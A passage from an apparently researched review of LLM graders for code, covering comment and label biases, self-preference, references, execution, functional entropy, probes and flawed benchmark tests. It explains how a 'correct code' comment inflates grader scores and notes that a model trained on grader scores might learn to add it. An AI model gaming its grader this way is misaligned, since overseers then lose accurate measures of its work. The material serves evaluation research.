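A cleaner test changes only the last line. A researcher takes a flawed chain that ends in a wrong answer, replaces that answer with the right one, and has the model grade both versions. The earlier steps are identical, so a grader that marks them separately should give them the same scores. If it scores them higher when the final answer is right, the answer is affecting its scores for the reasoning. The reverse test puts a wrong answer at the end of a sound chain, where only the score for the last step should drop.

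Programs need a different version of this test because their code doesn't contain the final answer. ICE-Score never shows the grader a program's output, but a strong model can work out what ten lines of arithmetic will return and compare the result with its own solution. Scores on problems that the grader fails to solve would show how much it relies on this shortcut.

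## What besides correctness moves a score?

A grader also reads text that has no effect when the program runs. Adding the comment `# correct code` above the faulty `if v` program doesn't fix it, so a grader that judges only behaviour should give it the same score.

### Comments, names and unused code

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested this with programs that people had submitted to beginners' contests on AtCoder, a competitive programming site. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they took 200 problems with one correct and one wrong solution each, and removed all comments. They then made six changes that don't affect what a program does. Four added comments, one replaced every variable name with 24 random letters, and one inserted a working function that the program never calls.

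Six graders reasoned step by step and then judged each program correct or incorrect. The table shows how accuracy changed for three of them, in percentage points averaged over the five languages.

| Change | GPT-4o, correct code | GPT-4o, wrong code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrong code | Llama 3.1 70B, correct code | Llama 3.1 70B, wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
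| None (accuracy, %) | 86.5 | 59.5 | 66.0 | 79.4 | 52.6 | 79.2 |
| "Correct code" comment | +6.3 | −11.0 | +16.2 | −16.8 | +26.8 | −22.5 |
| Comment crediting an expert | +1.3 | −2.1 | −1.8 | +0.2 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| Comment crediting a beginner | −5.2 | +6.3 | −12.4 | +6.2 | −1.5 | +0.8 |
| Comments misdescribing the task | −24.5 | +17.2 | −17.5 | +5.8 | −27.4 | +10.8 |
| Random variable names | −0.3 | −4.5 | +5.3 | −10.0 | 0.0 | −2.3 |
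| One unused function | −4.3 | +1.0 | −0.1 | −2.1 | −2.4 | −2.6 |

Some shifts were larger in individual programming languages. Misleading comments cut GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs by 26.7 points, from 86.5% to 59.8%. The "correct code" comment lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on wrong C++ programs by 15.8 points.

But the same comment raised Claude's accuracy on correct C++ programs by 16.6 points, so its overall accuracy hardly changed. The comment made Claude more lenient but no worse at distinguishing correct programs from incorrect ones. Llama 3.1 70B's overall accuracy even rose from 65.9% to 68.0%, because without the comment it had rejected nearly half of the correct programs. Misleading comments did more harm, lowering overall accuracy by 3.7 points for GPT-4o, 5.9 for Claude and 8.3 for Llama.

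Moon and colleagues' examples suggest that a comment can affect a grader's verdict in two ways. After a misleading comment, the grader repeated the false description in its own reasoning and used it to reject a correct program. After a "correct code" comment, the grader reasoned soundly but gave a verdict that didn't follow from its reasoning.

Moon and colleagues conclude that larger models are no more robust than smaller ones, partly because misleading comments shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points on average and Llama 3.1 8B's by only 11.7. However, Llama 3.1 8B accepted just 21% of the correct programs even without the comments, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The comments cut its correct acceptances by 78% and GPT-4o's by 28%, which suggests that the larger model was more robust.

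In two follow-up experiments, Gemini 2.0 Flash graded Python programs. Random names of two or more letters made the model more lenient, and longer names had a stronger effect. Adding eight unused functions, which made the programs about six times as long, raised its accuracy on correct code from 80% to 89% and lowered its accuracy on wrong code from 64% to 47%. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that this design can't separate the effect of length from that of apparent complexity.

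As a remedy, they also had Gemini write at least three tests from the task description, then work through the program on each test without running it. This shrank the accuracy drop that misleading comments caused on correct code from 10.8 points to 3.3. The "correct code" comment still raised accuracy on correct programs by 8.1 points (8.4 before) and lowered it on wrong ones by 6.7 (11.7 before). The remedy also lowered Gemini's accuracy on unmodified programs from 71.6% to 66.8%.

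All six graders date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may react less strongly, or differently.

### Which changes affect the ranking?

A surface feature changes how many correct and wrong programs the grader accepts. If the feature is equally common in every system's programs, the scores shift but the systems' ranking stays the same. A prompt that makes the grader stricter with every system, like the longer prompts in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, also mainly shifts the scores, not the ranking.

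A feature that affects scores can change the ranking of systems when only some of them use it in their programs. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average rates, a system that solves half the problems has an apparent accuracy of 43% without comments. If it starts every program with the comment "correct code", its apparent accuracy rises to 60%, the same as that of a system that solves 86% of the problems and leaves the comment out.

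Few models would write that comment by default, but one trained to get high scores from a grader might learn to. Naming style and length are more likely to cause unnoticed errors, because models differ in both without anyone intending it. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the grader, the random names raised the score of a system that solves half the problems by the same amount as a 17-point gain in true accuracy. Real naming styles differ less, so the effect should be smaller in practice.

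Comments that misdescribe the task would lower the rank of a system that leaves outdated comments in the code it edits. A beginner's disclaimer matters mostly when a grader compares students' programs with a model's. Claims of expertise would rarely change a ranking, because their effects on these three graders were small and inconsistent. Adding one unused function also didn't consistently raise or lower scores, but a system that habitually pads its programs could score higher with a grader like Gemini 2.0 Flash.

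### Labels on the answers

Besides the program and its comments, a grader's prompt can contain claims about the program. *Bias in the Loop* tested eleven such claims, plus the order of the answers, on CodeJudgeBench's pairs of programs, repairs and tests. For example, a note before the two answers describes the first as a refined revision and the second as the unrefined draft. None of the notes is true, and the code stays the same.

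The next table shows how often two small open models chose the first program on the code generation task, in percent.

| Description of the first program | Qwen3-4B, first is correct | Qwen3-4B, first is wrong | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, first is correct | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, first is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 24.6 | 61.0 | 55.7 |
| Refined revision | 76.7 | 34.5 | 86.9 | 83.2 |
| Confident, constructive tone | 76.4 | 33.2 | 92.6 | 91.6 |
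| Preferred by 90% of developers | 61.3 | 24.0 | 58.3 | 52.8 |
| From the grader's own model family | 67.4 | 26.1 | 63.5 | 53.8 |
| Extended and highly detailed | 57.6 | 19.8 | 30.4 | 27.9 |

Qwen2.5-Coder-3B could barely tell the programs apart even without a note, so a note easily changed its choice. When the note praised the first answer's tone, the model chose that answer about 92% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. Qwen3-4B was much better at the task, and the notes moved its choices by about 10 points or less. Calling an answer detailed made both models less likely to choose it, the opposite of the usual preference for long answers. However, the note only described the answer as detailed and didn't make it any longer.

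Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict in only about 49% of the code generation cases and 44% of all cases. It often failed because it kept writing until it reached its output limit. Its accuracy figures exclude the cases where it failed, which may have been harder.

The paper also reports results for a GPT model, but these can't be independent measurements. In each column, the GPT model's accuracy equals Qwen3-4B's plus a fixed amount, except where the sum would exceed 97.50%, in which case the table gives exactly 97.50%. For overall accuracy, the fixed amount is 12.48 points on code generation, 8.50 on repair and 19.03 on test writing, under all twelve conditions. These figures include the paper's most prominent GPT result, a fall from 77.46% to 62.51% on test writing. The text attributes that fall to a note about formatting and trivia, while the table lists it under a note naming a well-known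 model. Until someone explains the pattern, the audit is evidence about only two small models.

*Bias in the Loop* also ran each comparison twice with the same prompt. Without a note, Qwen3-4B repeated its verdict in 84% of code generation cases, 91% of repair cases and 71% of test-writing cases, while Qwen2.5-Coder-3B did so in 59%, 66% and 50%. With the note about tone, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's consistency on code generation rose to 86%, but a model can reach high consistency by following a label and ignoring the code. Choosing at random, with a 92% chance of picking the first answer each time, would give the same verdict twice in 85% of cases.

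Labels can change a ranking if they reveal which system wrote an answer or describe one system more favourably. Judging each pair in both orders cancels a preference for the first or second position, but it doesn't remove the effect of labels, because each label moves with its answer. The position preference can be large. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, general-purpose models lost 8 to 24 points of accuracy when they had to be right in both orders.

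### Favouring a family or recognising a better one

A grader's self-preference can extend to outputs from other models in the same family. It raises the scores of particular systems, so it can change the ranking whenever the grader or a related model is among the systems compared. But a Qwen model may prefer Qwen's answers because they are better.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how easily the two get mixed up. Graders from four families compared answers to 194 chat prompts, and no model judged its own answers, only those of a relative. Let P(j, c) be the average support that a grader from family j gives to answers from family c, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie. It splits into

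$$P(j,c)=0.5+b_c+\gamma_{jc},$$

where $b_c$ is how good family c's answers are according to the whole panel, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support from family j's grader.

A good way to test whether a grader favors its own family f is to compare its support for f's answers with the other graders' support for the same answers, which gives $\tfrac43\gamma_{ff}$. The more obvious test compares one grader's support for its own family with its support for the other three, but that gives $\tfrac43(b_f+\gamma_{ff})$, which also includes the quality of the answers.

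The Qwen and Yi graders favored their own models' answers equally, each supporting them 7.6 points more than the other graders did. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen grader and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi grader and 42.1% from the others. The same bonus was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. The obvious test instead makes Qwen look heavily biased (16.0 points) and Yi unbiased (−0.4 points).

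The bonus graders give to their own model family is large enough to affect rankings. Changing the make-up of a panel that balanced the four families altered 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes. One likely cause is familiarity, since graders assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family. Adjusting for this reduced the measured family effect by 61%.

Comparing graders with each other can't show which of them is right. The Qwen grader might detect merits in Qwen's answers that the others miss. Awuni and colleagues added human verdicts as a check and found the same family effect, but the two human raters agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48).

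### What test results add

When a model grades its own program against another, tests can settle which is better. If exactly one program passes, the model is right to pick its own if that is the one that passed and wrong if it failed, whatever caused the choice.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used this approach on mathematics (MATH500), general knowledge (MMLU) and Python tasks (MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests). Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own mathematics solution and only one of the two was right, its own was right 97% of the time. For the largest models, the figure was 81% to 89% on code and general knowledge.

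Those figures alone don't rule out bias, because a grader that always picked its own answer would also do well if its answers were usually right. Bias is easier to see when the grader's own answer is wrong and the other is right. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer in 86% of these cases. On code, the larger models did so in roughly 50% to 75%.

Even this may not be favouritism, because a model that gets a problem wrong probably finds it hard and might pick a wrong answer to it whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this by replacing the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem. They count as self-preference only how much more often the grader picks its own wrong answer than the other model's. Here are some of the results on MBPP+.

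| Grader | Probability of choosing its own wrong program (%) | Excess over another model's wrong program (points) | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8 | 10.3 | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.7 | 9.0 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 41.0 | 8.4 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15.3 | 0.5 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6 | 1.0 | 107 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.1 | −0.4 | 107 |

Across all of Roytburg and colleagues' experiments, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The three graders at the top of the table still show an excess of 8 to 10 points. Some of that excess could arise because a strong model's mistakes are more convincing than a weaker model's. However, the overall findings held when the researchers used only replacement answers from models of similar ability.

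They also found that, with the control in place, reasoning before the verdict was an inconsistent remedy for harmful self-preference, although Chen and colleagues had found that it helped. Qwen models sometimes favoured themselves more when they reasoned first.

### Newer graders

Most of the models in these three studies date from 2024. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested newer models on 177 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems. They turned each of 5,685 unit tests into a yes/no question that asked the grader whether a program would pass that test. For the tests each program failed, they measured how often the grader wrongly said it would pass. They then divided the grader's error rate on its own programs by its average error rate on unrelated models' programs. A ratio of 1 means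 no self-preference.

| Grader | Accuracy | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.15 | 16.57 to 24.58 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 5.97 | 4.91 to 7.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.78 | 1.58 to 1.99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 1.71 | 1.57 to 1.85 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.03 | 0.97 to 1.08 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.07 |

GPT-5 is the most accurate grader in the study and has by far the highest self-preference ratio. Its accuracy helps explain the ratio, because it rarely accepts other models' failures and the denominator is therefore tiny. Its own failures come mostly from problems it misunderstood, and it is likely to misunderstand them again when it grades. Pombal and colleagues say that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but the ratio in the table isn't adjusted for difficulty and has no equivalent of Roytburg and colleagues' control.

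A grader can overrate its own answers without being biased towards them, and for a ranking the cause hardly matters. If a grader accepts every wrong answer to the problems it can't solve and rejects all other wrong answers, it applies the same standard to every system. It still overrates itself, because it accepts all its own wrong answers but rejects some from weaker systems, which also fail on problems it can solve. Accepting wrong answers can raise a system's score only by its failure rate, so a system that passes 95% of the tests gains at most five percentage points, though that can be enough to change the order of the best systems.

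The bias may be larger where no test can check the answer. On medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues found that it shifted scores by up to 10 points, and that GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4. These figures are less certain than those for code because scores were compared with the majority vote of five graders.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each pick 20 story elements from a list of 200. All ten then rated the selections from 1 to 7. GPT-5.5 gave its own selections an average of 5.78 and the others' 4.92. But other graders also gave high ratings to the selections of some models that rated themselves highly. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for quality and each grader's strictness and excluded two graders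 whose scores hardly varied.

The design removes writing style, which a grader might use to recognise its own code, so the result doesn't rule out self-preference on programs. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) also reports no detectable preference for a model's own output, in a reanalysis of earlier data on how models choose between texts.

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the graders, sometimes falsely, that a selection was their own or another language model's. Selections labelled as the grader's own averaged about 4.9 and those labelled as another model's about 4.5, regardless of their actual source. All ten graders gave higher scores under the "own" label. This suggests that telling a current model whose work it is grading can raise the scores it gives its own work and lower those it gives its competitors' work, even when it shows no preference without the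 label.

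## Which additions make a grader's scores follow correctness more closely?

### A reference answer

A grader that is given a correct answer only has to recognise whether two short texts mean the same thing, instead of working out the answer itself. If the question is when a company was founded and the correct answer is 1987, the grader can accept "in March 1987" and reject "1978" without knowing anything about the company.

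Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested 54 models on this task with 1,994 answers to questions about articles, technical documents and company files. The grader sees each answer in two separate prompts, which present the answer and the reference in opposite orders. Each prompt returns a score $S_i$ of 0 (no match), 2 (partial match) or 4 (match), and the final score is

$$\text{score}=\tfrac12\left(\frac{S_1}{4}+\frac{S_2}{4}\right).$$

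If the grader gives a 4 in one order and a 2 in the other, the combined score is 0.75. Averaging reduces the effect of the order but requires a second call.

Three people also scored every answer, and their average kappa with each other was 0.80. Half of the 54 models agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other, or slightly better. Strong models had no clear advantage. Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.88 with the average human score, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.80 for the small Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4-turbo agreed far less with tests when it judged Java functions unaided, though code is also a harder subject.

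Matching is harder for programs because a reference solution is only one of many correct ones. No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike, so the grader has to estimate. An ambiguous scale can add to the problem. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* includes a prompt for comparing a code change with a reference on a scale from 1 to 5. A functionally equivalent change gets a 5 and one with "minor differences in implementation approach or style" gets a 4, so a correct change written in another way fits both descriptions.

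A reference still usually helps, as it did for ICE-Score and CodeJudge on most test-based benchmarks. It also makes some graders stricter. *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Judge, an agent that reads and runs changes to real codebases. Without the official fix as a reference, SWE-Judge's scores from reading the code rose by 18.4 percentage points.

The main drawback of a reference is that somebody has to write it. If the reference and the program being graded can both run, giving them the same inputs and comparing the outputs is a more direct check. A grader with a reference is most useful where that isn't possible.

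### Running the code

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested graders with and without a program's output. In 4,731 conversations, people ran programs by two models and voted for the better one or a tie. Fifteen models then judged the same pairs, first from the code alone and then with logs, plots or screenshots added. The table shows accuracy in percent for six of these models. Guessing among the three options would be right about a third of the time.

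| Grader | All tasks, code only | All tasks, with output | Problem solving, code only | Problem solving, with output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 63.8 | 43.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7 | 66.2 | 52.2 | 63.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 57.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7 | 64.1 | 57.3 | 64.2 |
| GLM-4.5V | 53.0 | 55.2 | 47.9 | 50.9 |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 54.5 |

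Thirteen of the 15 models improved, by 5.3 points on average. The other two, both InternVL3 models, lost 8 and 10 points. But they improved on problem-solving tasks, where the output is probably mostly text, so they may have trouble reading screenshots.

In Zhuo and colleagues' results table, the 13 models that improved gained an average of 6.8 points on problem solving, 5.4 on games and 3.4 on web pages. Only diagrams, at 13.7, clearly gained more than problem solving, so the table doesn't support their statement that the gains were smaller for problem solving. The gain on problem solving is encouraging because that category is closest to plain correctness. However, the labels are still the preferences of people who had seen the output themselves.

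In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave graders tools to run code and compared their verdicts with labels based on tests. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 changes to Django, a Python web framework, at three settings for how much work the model does before answering. All 90 changes had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong, so the graders had to find faults that those tests miss. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong changes the grader rejected and the share of correct changes it accepted. For a yes/no verdict, it equals AUROC.

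| Grader | Effort | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | low | 67% | 6% | 0.64 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | medium | 47% | 6% | 0.74 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | high | 45% | 6% | 0.74 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | low | 65% | 6% | 0.64 | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | medium | 60% | 9% | 0.66 | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | high | 49% | 9% | 0.71 | 4.7 cents |
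| Haiku 5.5 | low | 78% | 6% | 0.58 | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | medium | 64% | 20% | 0.58 | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | high | 51% | 11% | 0.69 | 0.8 cents |

More effort reduced false acceptances for every model, but even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong changes. Some of those acceptances may be defensible, because a language model that checked the labels judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the failing test checks for something the task description doesn't require. It found only six where the description clearly requires the tested behaviour, and Opus at medium or high effort accepted one of those. In 111 of the 290 acceptances of wrong changes, the grader described the defect in its feedback but passed the change anyway.

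Opus had also memorized many of the official fixes in training, but this didn't seem to help. It accepted 71% of the wrong changes when its review relied heavily on a memorized fix, and 46% otherwise. It may have accepted changes because they resembled the memorized fix, but changes to well-known code may also be harder to judge.

Shen and colleagues didn't test the graders without tools, so the results don't show how much running the code helps. The median review included only one or two test runs, and Opus at low effort ran no tests in 23 of 90 reviews. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies simulators written by language models, also found that graders often didn't run the code. A Haiku grader that could run the program did so in only 41.8% of cases, and a Sonnet grader did so in 11 of 50. At equal coverage, the Haiku grader accepted 1.4% wrong answers, while the paper's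 own testing method accepted none.

SWE-Judge ran tests in 46% of its evaluations of end-to-end tasks, which took about 40 steps each. Its judgements of code changes matched human ones in 95.6% of 113 cases. Guan and colleagues also examined 93 code changes on which SWE-Judge and ordinary test scripts disagreed, and people agreed with SWE-Judge on 94.6%. Some of the scripts had broken down or rejected valid alternatives. A grader that reads the logs can therefore correct for a faulty test set-up. But SWE-Judge also had the official fix, so its agreement with people can't be attributed to execution alone.

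Code can also run successfully despite a fault. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) describes patches that stop a kernel crash by returning early from a function, without fixing the cause. On patches for 79 bugs, the paper's grader agreed about 90% of the time with people who compared the patches with the developers' fixes.

### Agreement between several programs

If a model understands a task, the programs it writes on several attempts should behave alike even when they look different. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, use this to predict correctness without running anything. A language model compares the programs and judges whether they would give the same outputs. The first program starts a group, and each later one either joins a group whose first member it matches or starts a new group. If group C contains a share P(C) of the n programs, then

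$$H=-\sum_C P(C)\ln P(C),\qquad \text{confidence}=1-\frac{H}{\ln n}.$$

If three of five programs for the dictionary task remove only the `None` entries and the other two contain the faulty `if v`, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so H = 0.67. Since ln 5 = 1.61, the confidence is 1 − 0.67/1.61 = 0.58. It would be 1 if all five programs behaved alike and 0 if each behaved differently.

The 0.58 applies to the whole task, so the correct and faulty programs get the same score. A simpler measure in the same paper separates them by scoring each program on the share of the other programs that match it, which here is 2 out of 4 for a correct program and 1 out of 4 for a faulty one. Neither measure detects a mistake that all five programs share. The comparison may also miss this particular fault, because the model is prompted to treat minor variations in handling edge cases as equivalent.

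Bouchard and colleagues tested the method on 1,711 problems with five models from OpenAI and Google. For each problem, they scored one program and used ten more for comparison. The table shows AUROC averaged over the five models.

| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional entropy | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Share of matching programs | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Model's probability that its own program is correct | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
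| Model's certainty at its least certain token | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Functional entropy beats the model's own judgement by 0.04 to 0.07. Each problem contributes only one scored program, so these figures measure how well the method recognises the problems a model gets wrong, not whether it can pick the best of several programs for one problem.

The Java results may be low because some problems have unclear descriptions or faulty tests, so a model can be consistent and still fail. GPT-4o-mini solved 56% of the problems and the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 53%, which suggests that many failures have these causes.

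How agreement between programs is measured matters a great deal. When Bouchard and colleagues grouped programs with a model trained to compare ordinary sentences, it put nearly all of them in one group, and AUROC was usually close to 0.5. The language model they chose instead rarely grouped programs that behaved differently. In at least 93% of its groups with several programs, all members gave the same results when run. It more often made the opposite mistake of separating programs that behaved alike, which affected 10% to 18% of the Python programs. Bouchard and colleagues still prefer running the programs where good tests and a working environment exist.

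### Signals inside the model

A language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer, may contain information about correctness that doesn't reach its answer. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, 2026) tested this with two open models that judged their own programs with a single Yes or No. They trained a probe, a logistic regression, to predict the programs' test results from the hidden state just before the answer. A second probe used only a six-dimensional part of that state, which they chose because copying it from the model's run on one program into its run on another also transfers the verdict.

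The table shows the AUROC for program correctness when the probes were trained on one programming language and tested on the same language or another.

| Signal | Qwen3-Coder-30B, same language | Qwen3-Coder-30B, new language | gpt-oss-20b, same language | gpt-oss-20b, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the whole state | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
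| Probe on the six dimensions | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The probability of "Yes" is the most reliable score when the language or benchmark changes, because it needs no training on labelled programs. In a new language, Qwen's probes still score slightly higher than the probability of "Yes", but gpt-oss's no longer do. The results are similar on a new benchmark. The whole-state probe trained on contest problems scored 0.66 for Qwen and 0.58 for gpt-oss on practical library tasks, where the probability of "Yes" scored 0.65 for both.

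Campos and colleagues also tried to predict whether the model's verdict was right, which would show when a program needs further checks. For Qwen, the six-dimensional probe did best in a new language, scoring 0.73, compared with 0.67 for the whole state and 0.64 for the probability the model gave its verdict. No method predicted this reliably on a new benchmark.

Much of the probes' signal comes from the difficulty of the problem. For Qwen, a probe that read the hidden state before the model had written any code did as well (0.89) as one that read it after the model had seen the finished program. Every method had an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.64 among programs for the same problem in a new language. These signals can help decide which problems to test first, but they help little in choosing between two attempts at the same problem.

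Campos and colleagues also measured agreement between samples by the spread of their hidden states. For Qwen on contest problems, this measure predicted which problems the model would solve no better than chance (0.50). Two correct programs can have very different hidden states and still behave alike, so this finding is compatible with the results for functional entropy.

### Panels and shared errors

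A panel helps most when its members make different mistakes. If three graders each wrongly accept 20% of bad programs and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote wrongly accepts 10.4%. If they all accept the same 20%, the majority vote still wrongly accepts 20%.

Shen and colleagues report how often two graders missed the same faults among the 55 wrong changes.

| | Haiku (high effort) rejected | Haiku (high effort) accepted |
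|---|---|---|
| Opus (medium effort) rejected | 22 | 7 |
| Opus (medium effort) accepted | 5 | 21 |

With independent errors, both would have accepted about 13 of the wrong changes, but they accepted 21. The correlation between their errors is 0.57. For k graders whose errors have the same variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}.$$

With a correlation of ρ = 0.57 between graders' errors, averaging three graders' scores reduces the error variance to 71% of a single grader's, compared with 33% if the errors were independent. Adding more graders would never bring it below 57%.

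Both models come from Anthropic, and models from different companies may share fewer errors. But what graders catch seems to depend more on the change under review than on the choice of grader. Across the nine settings, differences between changes explained 56% of the variation in what the graders caught, while model and effort together explained 5%. Some of the overlap in errors could come from doubtful labels, because when a sound change is labeled "wrong", two graders that both accept it appear to share an error.

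A second review by the same model may add even less. Opus at high effort reviewed 20 of the changes again and repeated its first verdict on every one.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a panel of three models from different companies (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) to label how coding agents check their work. An adjudicator then reviews the evidence, with instructions not to follow the majority, and may add labels that all three models missed. This is a sensible protection against shared oversights, although a model acting as adjudicator can miss the same things.

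### Gains at equal cost

In Shen and colleagues' study, Haiku at high effort had a higher balanced accuracy than Opus, the larger model, at low effort (0.69 against 0.64), at less than a fifth of the cost. The comparison used only 90 changes, so the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort together cost 10.2 cents per review, slightly less than the 12.0 cents for Opus at high effort. If a rejection by either grader counts, the pair catches 34 of the 55 wrong changes, compared with 30 for Opus at high effort. The pair also rejects between four and six of the 35 correct changes, while Opus at high effort rejects two. The second grader mainly makes the review stricter, since the pair's balanced accuracy is between 0.72 and 0.75, about the same as the 0.74 for Opus at high effort.

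Functional entropy is expensive compared with asking a model about its own program. For a Python problem, GPT-4o's first program costs about 0.4 cents, the ten extra programs 3.6 cents, and the comparisons between 0.2 and 1.0 cents. The extra programs and comparisons raise AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. For GPT-4o-mini, AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.86, and the whole procedure costs about 0.4 to 1.1 cents. Using five extra programs instead of ten usually lowers AUROC by no more than 0.02.

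Probes take almost no compute to use, but training them requires labels from running tests on about a thousand programs. Written reasoning needs no labels. On 498 programs, it raised gpt-oss-20b's AUROC from 0.68 to 0.73, using about 1,100 extra tokens per program. The model's probes reached about 0.85 in the programming language they were trained on but at most 0.71 in a new one, so written reasoning may be the better choice when there are no labelled programs in the language being graded.

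## What must be checked before a grader's scores are reported or used?

### Errors in the tests

Most of the error rates in the earlier sections assume that the test results are correct. But if a weak test suite passes a broken function and the grader rejects it, the grader's correct decision is counted as a false rejection.

Crupi and colleagues looked for such suites before they used CoderEval. They first ran each problem's own reference solution, which failed its tests in 20 Java and 39 Python problems. Then they tried functions with an empty body, which passed in nine more Java problems. Finally, they tried functions that only return a fixed value, such as `null` or 0, which passed in another 17 Java problems and one Python problem. They dropped all of these problems, leaving 184 of 230 in Java and 190 of 230 in Python. Anyone validating a grader can repeat these checks with little effort,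 but they find only the crudest faults, since a suite that fails an empty function can still pass the `if v` program.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, has subtler faults, even though developers had screened every problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found flawed tests or descriptions in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accept only one particular implementation. For example, one suite imports a function, `get_annotation`, that isn't in the task description, so a correct fix without that function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check behaviour that the description leaves out.

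The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 struggled with, where overly strict tests would show up. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. The audit would have missed most tests that are too lax, because models tend to pass those.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Coding agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, which left 200 tasks classed as broken. A review by five engineers per task found 249. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common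 choice for the main fault was "tests that let incomplete fixes pass", compared with 4.1% for the agents. The agents may therefore be worse at noticing lax tests than strict ones.

Datacurve, a startup, used a language-model grader to audit the tests of SWE-Bench Pro, VentureBeat reported in May 2026. It drew 30 tasks at random, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and asked the grader whether each patch solved the problem. Judged against the grader's verdicts, the tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. For DeepSWE, Datacurve's own rival benchmark, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve has a commercial interest in this result, and the grader also makes mistakes. But a difference in this direction is plausible, because Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's tests as hand-written and aimed at observable behaviour, while SWE-Bench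 Pro takes its tests from the original code changes.

The tests accepted some wrong patches (8.5%) and rejected some correct ones (24%), but it isn't clear what these are percentages of. VentureBeat also reports that 32% of all verdicts were wrong, which is roughly the sum of the two. If the tests accepted 8.5% of the wrong patches and rejected 24% of the correct ones, the overall error rate would be between 8.5% and 24%. Either the percentages are shares of all patches, or the 32% is a mistake.

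### How wrong labels limit measured agreement

Suppose half of all patches are correct and a perfect grader judges them. The table shows how well that grader would appear to perform if its verdicts were compared with the results of tests that have the error rates Datacurve reports, under both readings of those percentages.

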